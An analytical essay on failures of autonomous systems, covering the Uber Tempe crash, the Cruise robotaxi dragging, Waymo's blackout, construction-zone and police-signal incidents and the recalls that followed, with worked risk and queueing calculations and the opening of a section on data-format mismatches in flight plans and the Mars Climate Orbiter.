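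A car can also avoid a pedestrian without stopping, because slowing down gives the person time to walk clear. The Volvo had a factory-fitted system that could warn the driver and brake automatically for pedestrians, but it was switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo simulated what this system would have done in 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. The system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking at 1.4 seconds. The car missed her in 17 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. These results came from the manufacturer and assumed that the sensors worked ideally. Thatcham Research, a British test centre, provided some independent support by repeating the scenario on a track with a dummy and a standard XC90. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed substantially before hitting it.

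Uber and Volvo switched the system off because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and because the brakes had no mechanism for prioritising competing commands. Ladkin pointed out that analysing every interaction between two safety systems can be a "monster task". He did not strongly blame Uber for the decision, but thought using different frequencies would have been a better solution. Uber changed its radar frequency after the crash.

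### The operator and the official cause

The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the automated system because her personal phone distracted her throughout the trip. A camera inside the car showed her looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put a phone, for 34% of the time the car was moving. Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds. She looked down again 6 seconds before the impact and did not look up until about 1 second before it. The phone's streaming records show a television programme playing for the whole trip, but according to Green, Vasquez said she was using the messaging app Slack for work. The camera did not show the screen, but either activity took her eyes off the road.

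An attentive operator would probably have prevented the crash. In a police test at the site, in the same lighting, an officer in the same car could make out a pedestrian from 637 feet (194 metres). The NTSB allowed that a driver coming out of the bend might not have noticed Herzberg until 3.9 seconds before impact, but calculated that the operator would still have had 1.9 seconds to begin full braking. It appears to have subtracted the car's stopping time from the 3.9 seconds, which is cautious because a braking car covers less ground than one at full speed. Calculated by distance, the car needed about 22 of the available 74 metres to stop, which would have left the operator roughly 2.6 seconds to begin braking.

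Green objects that naming Vasquez as the probable cause does not fit the NTSB's own analysis. The report describes at length how people lose vigilance when they watch a reliable machine, and Vasquez had completed the same route 73 times. Green argues that Uber made her inattention inevitable, and that the NTSB named her because she was the last person who could have intervened. The criticism of the label is fair, but it excuses too much of her behaviour. Some loss of attention may be inevitable on a monotonous route, but she could have avoided having a television programme playing, and Uber's rules prohibited phone use. The NTSB also listed several contributing factors, including Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency, Herzberg's crossing away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's lax oversight.

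Regardless of how well Vasquez did her job, the design relied on her almost completely. In an emergency that exceeded the software's limits, only she could brake hard. She had to notice the danger unaided, because the software gave no alert until 0.2 seconds before impact, when the car was less than 4 metres from the pedestrian. Uber also expected operators to step in only if a collision was imminent, so even an attentive operator might have waited to see whether the car would brake by itself. If she took 1.5 seconds to react, she could have waited only about one second before it was too late to stop.

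Uber had meanwhile removed another protection, the second person in each test car. Until autumn 2017, one person watched the road and the other recorded events on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to a single operator with a tablet. It filmed its operators but rarely checked the recordings, although it had caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018. According to Wired, operations manager Robbie Miller emailed executives five days before the crash and urged them to put a second operator back in every car.

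In March 2019 a prosecutor found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber (Fortune, 2019). But prosecutors charged its employee, Vasquez, with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation (Billeaud and Snow, 2023, *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car*).

### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed on 20 December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. By then it had changed several rules that had contributed to the software's failure to respond. The new software kept an object's earlier positions when its category changed, and it could assume that a pedestrian intended to cross the road away from a crosswalk. Uber removed action suppression, raised the jerk limit to 20 m/s³ and allowed the car to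 brake hard even when it could only reduce the force of a collision. It also left Volvo's warning and braking system switched on.

Uber then ran the sensor data from the crash through a version of its software from September 2018. It reported that this version recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, predicted that she would cross the car's path, and began to brake more than 4 seconds before impact. This is good evidence that the recorded data contained enough information to prevent the crash, but weaker evidence that the new software was safe in general, because Uber ran the test itself on a case it already knew about. The software also included other changes, so the result does not show how much retaining the tracking history contributed.

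Uber also reported that removing action suppression had not increased false alarms, but that finding applied only to speeds up to 25 mph. Even under the old braking limits, a car could stop in about 16 metres from 25 mph, compared with 42 metres from 44.8 mph. The lower speed alone would have given the software much more time to correct a wrong category.

Uber put a second person back in each car and installed a camera system that chimed when the person in the driver's seat looked away from the road for several seconds. The system also sent a report to a supervisor.

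## Cruise robotaxi, San Francisco 2023: moving off with a person underneath

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco whom another car had just thrown into its path. The robotaxi braked to a stop with the woman underneath it, then pulled forward about 20 feet (6 metres), dragging her along the road. She survived with severe injuries. Cruise's software had lost track of her position and, after hitting her, chose a manoeuvre that would have been reasonable if she had been beside the car. This differed from the failure in Tempe, where Uber's software did not predict where a pedestrian was going.

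Cruise hired Exponent, an engineering consultancy, to find the technical causes. Cruise (2024) published Exponent's analysis, with many passages blacked out, as an appendix to a law firm's report on the company's conduct. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024), a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, combined the timings from both documents into one sequence and drew harsher conclusions. Koopman had no other data from the car, so both accounts depend on what Cruise supplied.

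### From the green light to the final stop

The robotaxi, which had no passengers, was waiting at a red light in the right-hand lane, with a Nissan to its left. After the light turned green, the woman started to cross the far side of the junction from right to left, against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She cleared the robotaxi's lane but stopped in front of the Nissan because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan's driver hit her without braking and later fled.

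| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | Event | Robotaxi's speed |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | pedestrian enters the crosswalk | 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 | she leaves the robotaxi's lane | 13.5 mph |
| −4.7 | she stops in the Nissan's lane | 15.0 mph |
| −2.9 | the Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph | 17.6 mph |
| −2.0 | the software drops its track of her | about 17.6 mph |
| −1.17 | she separates from the Nissan | 17.9 mph |
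| −0.78 | she lands in the robotaxi's lane | 18.4 mph |
| −0.25 | the software commands braking and steering | 19.1 mph |
| 0 | the robotaxi hits her | 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | its left front wheel runs over her | braking |
| 1.78 | it stops | 0 |
| 1.83 | it starts to pull over | up to 7.7 mph |
| 3.8 | its traction control responds to a slipping wheel | up to 7.7 mph |
| 5.8 | the software registers a driving problem and begins to stop the car | slowing |
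| 8.8 | it stops for good | 0 |

The software tracked the Nissan and the woman correctly until the Nissan hit her. About 4.8 seconds before the robotaxi also hit her, the software's predicted paths for the two were already consistent with a collision between them. But the planner checked only whether either path would conflict with the robotaxi's, and neither did. It had no step for predicting that two other road users might hit each other, or where one of them might end up afterwards.

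The software lost continuous track of the woman while the Nissan was carrying her. After that it classified her correctly only occasionally, the last time 0.3 seconds before impact. It still detected something in the road ahead. Unlike Uber's software, Cruise's treated an unidentified object as a possible pedestrian, and it braked hard, but too late to slow the car by more than 0.5 mph before contact.

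### Three errors behind the decision to pull over

After a collision, Cruise's software estimated how severe it was and chose a response, using inputs that included the type of object and which side of the car was hit. The software could make an emergency stop and stay put, or make an "outermost lane stop", which meant pulling over out of traffic. For this purpose it treated everything other than a vehicle or a large object as a pedestrian, so the response depended on where it located the woman, and its failure to identify her made no difference.

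The software located impacts using the tracks of nearby objects from just before contact. The woman was lying close in front of the car, where its bodywork hid most of her from the lidar. Only one leg, bent up and out towards the next lane, was in view. The software used these patchy detections to place her at the side of the car, so it recorded a side collision instead of a frontal one. Exponent identified this as the root cause of the second movement.

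Images from a camera on the left of the car could have corrected the error, because they showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs from the collision until the final stop. The software briefly detected the legs but never classified or tracked them, so they did not affect the decision to move. Koopman (2024), in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, infers that the training data had contained no images of legs sticking out from under the car. If so, adding such images to the training data was a possible remedy, as was adding a sensor beneath the car.

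The third error was in the map. The robotaxi was already in the outermost lane when it stopped, which is where the manoeuvre was supposed to take it. But the map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software did not accept it as a suitable place to stop. With a correct map, the car would probably have stayed where it was even after misreading the collision. Koopman points out that map errors are inevitable, so a decision this dangerous should not depend on the map being right.

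### Why pulling over looked safe

Pulling over would have made sense if the software had been right about the side collision. A person knocked away from the side of a car is not in front of its wheels, and a car stopped in a traffic lane at night can block an ambulance or be hit from behind. Cruise had designed the manoeuvre to reach a minimal risk condition away from moving traffic. San Francisco's emergency services had also complained for months about robotaxis blocking roads. Koopman suspects this pressure influenced the design, but the published material doesn't confirm it.

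The software acted on the most likely explanation without allowing for the chance that it was wrong. In the rule that compares p × H with D, p is here the probability that someone is trapped under the car, H is the harm of dragging them, and D is the harm of keeping the car stopped in the lane until someone has checked under it. If, to use invented figures, H is 50,000 units and D is 5, the car should move only if p is below 1 in 10,000.

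If the software treats a side collision as certain, p is zero and the car pulls over. But suppose that 1 in 100 apparent side collisions with pedestrians are really frontal, and that 1 in 10 frontal collisions leave the person under the car. Then p is 1 in 1,000 and p × H is 50, ten times the harm from waiting. So even a collision detector that is right 99% of the time would not be accurate enough to justify moving off without a check.

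The robotaxi had stronger warnings than that. It had recently tracked a pedestrian a few feet away, lost track of her as another car hit her, and struck something its software treated as a possible person. Its anti-lock brakes had then activated as a wheel went over her. Exponent accepted that an alert human driver would have known there had been some kind of impact and would have investigated before driving on. The car stood still for about 0.05 seconds, and nothing in the published sequence suggests that its software looked for the missing pedestrian in that time.

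This was a case of incomplete information, because the decision depended on the pedestrian's position and the software had that wrong. It was also an unforeseen situation, because Cruise had specified no suitable behaviour for when a pedestrian disappears from tracking just before a collision. The simplest would have been to stay still, which would not have required the software to find her.

### A stop for the wrong reason

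The manoeuvre could have continued for up to 100 feet (30 metres), but it ended sooner because the woman's body resisted the car's movement and made a wheel slip. Traction control, which limits wheelspin, responded 3.8 seconds after the impact. The software was also comparing how far each wheel had turned, and the difference between the left rear wheel and the other three was steadily growing. At 5.8 seconds the difference was large enough for the software to register that the car's ability to drive had deteriorated, and the car began to stop.

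Cruise had designed this check to catch malfunctions in the car. It ranked them on a five-level scale, from minor problems that could wait until the end of the day to a total loss of the main driving system. The stop was the right action, but the software never registered that anyone was underneath. If the person had offered less resistance, or the road had given better grip, the difference between the wheels might have been too small to trigger the check.

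The check was also slow. The robotaxi had been moving for four seconds before it detected the problem, and it took another three to stop. Exponent describes the response as an "immediate stop", but Koopman argues that the stop was gradual, which fits the timings and Cruise's description of the second most serious level on its scale.

Remote assistance came too late to prevent the dragging. Cruise's assistants worked in Arizona and responded only when a car requested help. The robotaxi sent a request after the collision but set off without waiting for a response. The assistants connected within five seconds of the impact, which is fast for a person, but by then the car had been pulling over for up to three seconds.

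According to notes from interviews Cruise held later, one assistant described seeing the pedestrian flung onto the bonnet and hearing bumps, and another saw that the car was already pulling over. The law firm could not interview either of them to confirm this. If the notes are accurate, waiting about ten seconds might have given the assistants enough information to keep the car still, although remote assistants also make mistakes. Koopman also argues that Cruise removed safety drivers from its cars too early, and that a person on board could have stopped the car and called for help. A bystander called the emergency services about two minutes after the crash, and there is no indication that Cruise or its contractors did.

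### Whether the first impact was avoidable

Exponent attributed the robotaxi's collision with the woman to the Nissan, which had thrown her into the robotaxi's path. It found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed, and the law firm wrote that the accident would never have happened without the hit-and-run driver. Cruise went further in a statement accompanying the documents, saying that its car "unavoidably struck her".

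Koopman calls the point about the other driver "narrowly true". The Nissan's driver caused the first collision and put the woman in the robotaxi's lane, but had no part in the robotaxi's decision to pull over. Exponent and Koopman both hold that a human driver would have stayed put, so they differ less about the dragging than their conclusions suggest. They disagree mainly about the robotaxi's first impact.

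Exponent's calculations, which include the delay in the brakes, show that the robotaxi would have stopped in time if it had commanded full braking when the woman landed in its lane, 0.78 seconds and 6.6 metres before impact. Exponent's summary nevertheless suggests that the collision "may not have been avoidable", even if the software had reacted to the Nissan hitting the woman.

Stopping from that moment would have required the software to react instantly, which is unrealistic. Koopman acknowledges that some delay may be unavoidable, given the risk of false alarms. But the Nissan hit the woman 2.1 seconds before she landed. At the speeds in the table, the robotaxi was about 23 metres from the eventual point of contact when the Nissan hit her, and it needed less than 7 metres to stop. If the software had taken one second to respond, the robotaxi would still have stopped about 9 metres short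 of that point.

Exponent's pessimism is more reasonable for human drivers. It assumed that a driver takes 2 to 3 seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night, and concluded that a reasonable driver would probably have hit her too. It appears to have added the braking time to the reaction time, which slightly understates the driver's chances, as the NTSB's similar calculation did in Tempe. Based on stopping distance, a driver who began braking within 2.1 seconds of the Nissan's impact could have stopped in time. Only the quickest drivers in Exponent's range would have reacted that fast, so most would still have hit her, though many at a lower speed.

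Koopman also criticizes how the robotaxi drove in the seconds before anyone was hit. It sped up from 5.5 to 13.5 mph while the woman was crossing its lane, because the software predicted she would be out of the way by the time it arrived. California law requires drivers approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to slow down or take other action needed to protect the pedestrian, so Koopman thinks the car may have broken the law.

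Accelerating left less room for anything the prediction did not cover, although the prediction was correct and many human drivers pull away the same way. If the robotaxi had held 13.5 mph once the woman left its lane, it would have been about 13 metres from the point of contact when she landed, twice the actual distance. Even with the same half-second delay before braking, it would have stopped at least 3 metres short. Holding that speed would have added about one second to its travel time.

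Koopman says it is quite foreseeable for a car to knock a pedestrian into another lane, though he reports that Cruise staff dismissed the sequence of events as "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". If the software slowed down whenever a collision seemed likely in the next lane, it would have more time to react wherever the pedestrian landed. It would not need to predict exactly where, which may well be impractical.

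Exponent found no software fault, which is best understood to mean that the programs ran as Cruise had designed them. Koopman treats the crash as an example of functional insufficiency. That description fits the missing check for collisions between other road users and the misread impact, but not the mislabelled lane edge, which was an ordinary error in the map data.

### The recall

When Cruise briefed state and federal regulators the next day, it did not point out the dragging, and poor internet connections may have kept the regulators from seeing it on the video. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and the chief executive and other senior managers left the company.

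On 2 November, Cruise recalled the collision-detection software in 950 vehicles. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the software could make a car pull over when it should stay still, for example after hitting a pedestrian who was low on the ground in front of it. Cruise had developed an update that it said would have kept the car stationary on 2 October.

From past driving data and simulations, Cruise estimated that a collision of this kind with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. The crash itself gives a rough check on that range. Cruise's cars had driven a little over five million miles in total. If such collisions happen at random at a fixed rate, the probability of at least one in that distance is

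1 − e^(−miles × rate).

This gives about 39% at one per 10 million miles and about 5% at one per 100 million. A single crash cannot establish the rate, but it is more likely if the true rate is near the higher end of Cruise's range. If each of the 950 vehicles drove 50,000 miles a year, the fleet would have almost five such collisions a year at the higher rate and about one every two years at the lower. The day after the crash, Cruise's chief executive called it an extremely rare "edge case", but a large fleet can have fairly regular collisions of a kind that is rare for any one car.

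The remedy was also narrower than Koopman's list of problems: it changed how the car responded after a collision. The recall report doesn't mention any change to how the software handled likely collisions between other road users or accelerated towards occupied crosswalks, and it doesn't specify whether the updated car would wait for a person's approval before moving again. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), had opened a wider investigation into whether Cruise's cars were cautious enough around pedestrians. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) records five collisions with pedestrians, three of which caused injuries, and notes that the car took avoiding action in all five. NHTSA closed the investigation in January 2025, citing the recall and Cruise having ceased operating. Because Cruise stopped operating, its updated cars never drove the many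 millions of driverless miles needed to show how well the update worked.

### The same problem in other robotaxis

Robotaxis operated by Amazon's subsidiary Zoox later proved to have a similar weakness. On 8 May 2025, an e-scooter rider ran into a stopped Zoox robotaxi in San Francisco and fell to the ground right beside it. The robotaxi then started to move, but did not touch the rider. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) explains that a car that was stationary or moving at less than 0.5 metres per second could lose track of a person lying next to it and drive off. Zoox paused its driverless service, updated the software and recalled all 270 affected vehicles. Both companies' software had trouble with people on the ground very close to the car, where sensors designed to detect things farther away have a poor view.

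Learning to drive from examples may leave the same gap. *PlanT 2.0* (2025) tested a driving model in the widely used CARLA simulator after training it only on successful drives. In numerous cases the model kept accelerating after a collision, and often hit something else, because it had no examples of what to do after a crash. The simulator sometimes gave a higher score to a car that pushed its way out and finished the route than to one that stayed put. Cruise's engineers had written explicit rules for what to do after a collision, so these results don't explain its crash. They suggest, however, that replacing such rules with learned behaviour would not solve the problem unless the training also covered crashes.

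A Waymo robotaxi came closer to what Koopman recommends after it hit a nine-year-old in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026. The child had run out between stopped cars near a school and reported minor injuries. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the robotaxi stopped in its lane almost immediately. A remote assistant in Michigan called the emergency services and only later directed the car to the kerb. This case was much easier than Cruise's because the child had got up and walked to the side of the road, leaving little doubt about whether anyone was under the car.

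## Waymo robotaxis, 2025–2026: blackouts, closed freeways and police signals

Between December 2025 and November 2026, robotaxis run by Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, repeatedly mishandled situations that most human drivers manage. They blocked streets during a power failure in San Francisco, drove into freeway lanes and ramps that road crews had closed, and responded badly to police officers who were directing or holding back traffic. Waymo had at least partly planned for such situations, but its plans did not cover what the cars encountered. Most of the published explanations come from Waymo and are much less detailed than the NTSB's account of the Tempe crash.

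### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco. Fortune (2025) describes videos of Waymo cars reaching traffic lights that were out. Some cars blinked their hazard lights and stopped without crossing. Others stopped in the middle of the intersection, and drivers had to swerve around them.

A competent driver would have treated each dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where everyone stops and takes turns. The driver would also have inferred from the dark windows and street lamps that the power was out across the district and that the next light would probably be dark too.

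Waymo's software already treated dark signals as four-way stops. A car may also request a "confirmation check" before it crosses, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the outage produced so many requests at once that a backlog formed. Human operators had to review each request, and cars stopped while waiting for an answer, according to InsideEVs. Waymo had introduced the checks as a precaution early in its deployment and says they worked well in smaller outages.

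The 7,000 crossings are good evidence that the cars could usually handle a dark signal. Waymo did not give the number of requests or the length of the delays, so we can't tell how often the cars got stuck.

### How a queue stalls a fleet

Asking a person for confirmation works well if the requests arrive at different times. Suppose a city has 600 robotaxis and 20 remote assistants, and each request takes half a minute to answer (these figures are invented). The assistants can answer 40 requests a minute. If each car asks for help once an hour on an ordinary day, the fleet sends 10 requests a minute and nearly every car gets an immediate answer.

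During a blackout, each car might need help after every 10 minutes of driving. If all 600 cars kept moving, they would send 60 requests a minute, which is more than the assistants can answer, so a queue forms. Cars in the queue send no new requests, and the queue stops growing when only 400 cars are still moving, because those 400 send exactly 40 requests a minute. The other 200 are standing still at any given moment, and each of them waits

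200 / 40 = 5 minutes.

Stationary cars also block other cars, which then need help themselves. If each car needs help after every 5 minutes of driving, only 200 can be moving at any time. The other 400, two-thirds of the fleet, stand still, and the wait doubles to 10 minutes, although each car can drive as well as before.

The order in which assistants answer the cars matters too. According to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some robotaxis were blocking others. A car at the back of a line can't use its answer while the car in front is still waiting for one, so assistants may have to free particular cars first. This is difficult if they and the software treat each car as independent.

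The harm from waiting, D, is small when one car pauses for a few seconds, but it includes blocked streets and delayed fire engines when hundreds of cars pause for minutes.

Waymo's main fix was to give its cars information about regional power cuts so they could cross dark intersections "more decisively". Waymo doesn't specify what the confirmation checks were for, but one plausible purpose is to make sure a light is really out. Suppose that on an ordinary day 1 light in 10,000 is out, and a car's cameras fail to see a working light equally often. About half of the lights that look dark are then working, so asking a person is well worthwhile. In a district where half the lights are out, only about 1 in 10,000 of the lights that look dark is working, so asking adds almost nothing. If that was the purpose, information about the outage lets the car skip the check at very little risk.

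This fix covers power cuts, but other disasters could produce the same rush of requests. In a news story carried by LexisNexis, Koopman argued that regulators should respond to the blackout by requiring proof that robotaxis can handle an earthquake. An earthquake could block roads and cut mobile connections as well as the power, so some cars might be unable to reach an assistant. In December, Waymo could still direct its cars to pull over and park, and it returned them to their depots in waves.

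### Closed ramps and lanes

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025, according to CyberGuy's *Waymo recalls robotaxis over construction-zone risk*. The cars' first recorded problems with freeway closures came the following spring. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) to NHTSA lists one car that drove past ramp closure signs into a planned construction zone in Phoenix on 11 April, and five that did so on 19 April. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and entered lanes where construction was under way. Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of the Bay Area cars, said it "started freaking out" as it approached where several lanes merged (The Washington Times, 2026).

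A competent driver would treat a ramp with a closure sign as closed, however clear the road beyond it looked. They would also treat a line of cones as a barrier, even though a car fits through the gaps, and expect workers or machinery further along even if none were in sight.

Waymo gave two causes, which may have acted together. The software failed to recognise the construction zone, a case of incomplete information. It was also "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", which means it gave priority to avoiding the wrong danger. The recall report does not identify the other hazards.

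An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose that staying in an open lane while traffic merges carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a crash. The lane behind the cones looks empty, so the software estimates the chance of a crash there at 1 in 100,000 and steers into it. If crews often park machinery beyond the range of the sensors, the true chance might be 1 in 100. The delivery robot made the same mistake with the parked van.

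An absolute ban on entering closed lanes would prevent this, but it would also stop a car from following a police officer's signal to drive through the cones, or from swerving between them when that is the only way to avoid a crash. Waymo instead changed the software to give construction zones more weight against other hazards and to recognise them more reliably. It also made the cars slow down when they detect that they *may* be in a construction zone. This is especially useful because the software doesn't have to be certain. Braking at 7 m/s², a car needs about 60 metres to stop from 65 mph, but only 15 metres from half that speed.

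The incidents also clustered, with five cars making the error on one day in April and seven on one day in May. Like Amazon's two drones, cars running the same software are likely to repeat one another's mistakes. But after the first car in a fleet goes wrong, the operator can reroute the others. Waymo has since changed its operations to identify planned closures better and to let remote assistants do more for a car that has entered one.

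### Police signals

On 6 November 2026, California Highway Patrol officers ran a traffic break, in which patrol cars slow or stop every lane behind them, on Interstate 280 in San Francisco so that debris could be cleared ahead. Potter, in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*, describes a Waymo car that edged towards an opening near the patrol cars and then hesitated. The officers closed the gap, and the car returned to the line. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, adds that the car drove briefly onto the shoulder.

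Drivers can respond correctly to a traffic break without knowing what one is. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan recalls encountering one soon after moving to California. Hogan had never heard of the practice, but saw police cars swerving across the lanes with their lights on, slowed down and stayed behind them. A driver can infer that the police are blocking the road on purpose and that no one should drive through the gaps between their cars. The robotaxi behaved as if the patrol cars were ordinary slow traffic. Hogan thinks a collision was unlikely because robotaxis are good at avoiding obstacles. Even so, people clearing debris may be standing in the road because they believe it is empty.

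The other police problem involved hand signals at intersections. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), a Waymo car was following an officer's directions when something briefly obstructed the officer, and a collision followed. Rivers describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals. The two accounts suggest that the software stopped following the officer's directions once the car could no longer detect the officer.

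A competent driver would have kept waiting, because a truck passing in front of an officer does not cancel the officer's order. Uber's software made a similar error when it discarded Herzberg's earlier positions. Waymo had already filed *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) with NHTSA in December 2025 about cars that stopped for school buses and then set off too early.

A car that remembers an officer's instruction to stop may not see the officer later wave it on or walk away. If it waited indefinitely, it would block the intersection. The software therefore needs a rule for how long an instruction lasts, and perhaps a way to creep forward until the car can see the officer again. Hogan also points out that the person waving a car through a red light may not be a police officer.

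### Two rounds of repairs and a ban

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | six cars enter closed construction zones in Phoenix |
| 18 May | seven cars enter closed lanes in the Bay Area |
| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving |
| 8 June | Waymo decides to recall 3,871 vehicles |
| 16 to 29 June | Waymo updates the software, and freeway driving begins to resume on 25 June |
| 1 October to 6 November | eight more incidents in closed lanes |
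| 6 November | Waymo issues another update for closed lanes and completes one for hand signals; a car tries to pass a traffic break |
| 9 November | three more cars enter closed lanes |
| 11 November | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from freeways |
| 17 November | the ban becomes public, and Waymo's nationwide freeway pause is announced |
| 19 November | Waymo files two more recalls |

NHTSA received the first version of the June recall report on the 17th. It contained only a general promise of better software. The amended version of 2 July describes the changes to recognition, priorities and speed. By then, Waymo had updated every car that could drive without a person on board.

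The November recall for closed lanes shows that these changes were not enough. Waymo meant its 6 November update to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the filing quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). Three days later, three cars entered lanes that crews had marked with cones. The June changes may still have made such errors less frequent, but checking this would require the number of errors per freeway mile before and after those changes, and the June report gives no mileage.

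*California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), without waiting for a collision, called the driverless freeway service an "imminent hazard to public safety". The DMV cited repeated entries into construction zones despite earlier corrections. Its examples were the traffic break and an incident on 5 November, when three cars entered an active closure on US Route 101. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all five areas that had them, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

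Waymo replied that the Route 101 incident had caused no collision or injury. It also called the episodes "largely isolated incidents", according to Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. That description is hard to accept for eleven incidents in under six weeks, the last three of them just after a repair. The absence of collisions is real evidence, but eleven incidents are too few to be reassuring. If each carried a probability p of a collision, the chance of eleven without one would be

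(1 − p)¹¹.

If each incident had about a 24% chance of causing a collision, there would still be a 5% chance that all eleven would be harmless, so this record does not rule out a risk that high. The evidence is weaker still because three of the cars entered the same closure within a short time and faced much the same conditions.

The closed-lane recall covers 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole driverless fleet. It includes both the fifth and sixth generations of Waymo's system, while the June recall covered only the fifth. Rivers reported that, as of 30 November, Waymo had no final remedy for closed lanes. As an interim measure, Waymo is keeping driverless cars off freeways, which narrows their operational design domain. The restriction avoids the problem while it is in force, but the software still has the fault. Waymo had already finished the update for hand signals when it filed that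 recall. Before the cars return to freeways, the DMV wants proof that they can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Potter notes that the DMV has set no timetable, and that Waymo is still testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel.

### The arithmetic of rare situations

Waymo has repaired these faults mostly one at a time. Another recall, in May 2026, dealt with flooded roads. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a car on a faster road might slow down for a flooded lane but not stop. Hogan expects companies to keep solving such problems "as they come". How well that works depends on how many kinds of unusual situations exist and how often each occurs.

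Suppose there are 1,000 kinds, and each occurs once per 100 million miles. A fleet then meets an unusual situation of some kind every

100,000,000 / 1,000 = 100,000 miles.

If the fleet meets an unsolved situation every 100,000 miles and drives five million miles a week, it meets 50 a week. Completely fixing one kind of situation removes 0.1% of them, so the fleet then meets one every 100,100 miles.

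A fleet would also take a long time to encounter all 1,000 kinds of situation. If the situations occur at random, the share of kinds it has never encountered is e^(−miles / 100 million). About 370 kinds would remain after 100 million miles, roughly the distance Waymo had driven without a human driver by December 2025, and about 67 would remain after 270 million miles. When one of the remaining kinds first occurred, the cars might have to handle it without any example to learn from.

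Some unusual situations are more common than others, so repairs are more worthwhile than the example suggests. If one kind makes up a tenth of all unusual situations, a single repair takes care of that tenth. Freeway construction is a good candidate because crews often close lanes, and Waymo's cars made the error at least 24 times between April and November.

One repair can also cover many situations. A car that stays behind any police vehicle blocking the road needs no separate rule for a traffic break, a parade or an accident. Slowing down whenever something looks unfamiliar would cover even more, provided the software can detect unfamiliar things. But general precautions can fail too. Stopping to ask a person, for example, jammed the streets of San Francisco when too many cars did it at once.

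### How a good average can coexist with serious failures

Waymo's overall crash record is much better than these incidents might suggest. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (Fortune, November 2026) reports the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, in which Waymo found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Waymo made the comparison itself, but over that many miles, chance alone could hardly explain such a difference.

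Extending the example shows how robotaxis can mishandle unusual situations and still have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Suppose that comparable human drivers have four injury crashes per million miles, or 1,080 in 270 million miles. An 82% reduction leaves the robotaxis with about 194. Over the same distance, they encounter 2,700 unusual situations. If they mishandle one in ten, and one in ten of those errors injures somebody, unusual situations cause 27 of the 194 crashes. Handling every unusual situation perfectly would increase the reduction only from 82% to 84.5%.

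Most of the advantage therefore comes from ordinary driving, where a machine that never drinks or looks at a phone can avoid many common crashes. The other 243 errors in the example injure nobody, so they don't appear in the injury figures. The eleven incidents in closed lanes that autumn and the cars that blocked intersections during the blackout are missing from those figures for the same reason.

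The 82% figure is also weak evidence about freeways. Public freeway rides began only in November 2025, and Waymo restricted them for part of May and June 2026, so most of the 270 million miles were probably on other roads. California barred the cars from freeways but let them continue on city streets, which is consistent with both the crash record and the incidents.

An average failure rate also doesn't show when failures happen. Two hundred robotaxis that each stall for five minutes on different days of the year cause small delays in different places, but 200 stalling on the same evening in a city without power can block the streets that fire engines need.

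## UK flight plans 2023 and Mars Climate Orbiter 1999: data that two systems read differently

On 28 August 2023, a single flight plan shut down UK air traffic control's automatic processing of flight plans, and more than 700,000 passengers faced cancellations or delays. The plan was valid, but it contained the code "DVL", which stands for both a place in North Dakota and a place in France. In 1999, NASA lost the spacecraft Mars Climate Orbiter after one program supplied thruster data in pound-force seconds and another read them as newton-seconds.

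Both incidents were ontological mismatches involving automated data-processing systems, not robots. They are useful here because investigators documented them unusually well and because autonomous machines also act on data from other systems.

### One route in two formats

The flight plan was for a French Bee flight from Los Angeles to Paris. The airline submitted it in the standard international format to Eurocontrol, which coordinates air traffic across Europe. This format describes a route as a series of waypoints (named points on the map) and airways (fixed routes between them). An airline that names an airway does not have to list every waypoint along it.

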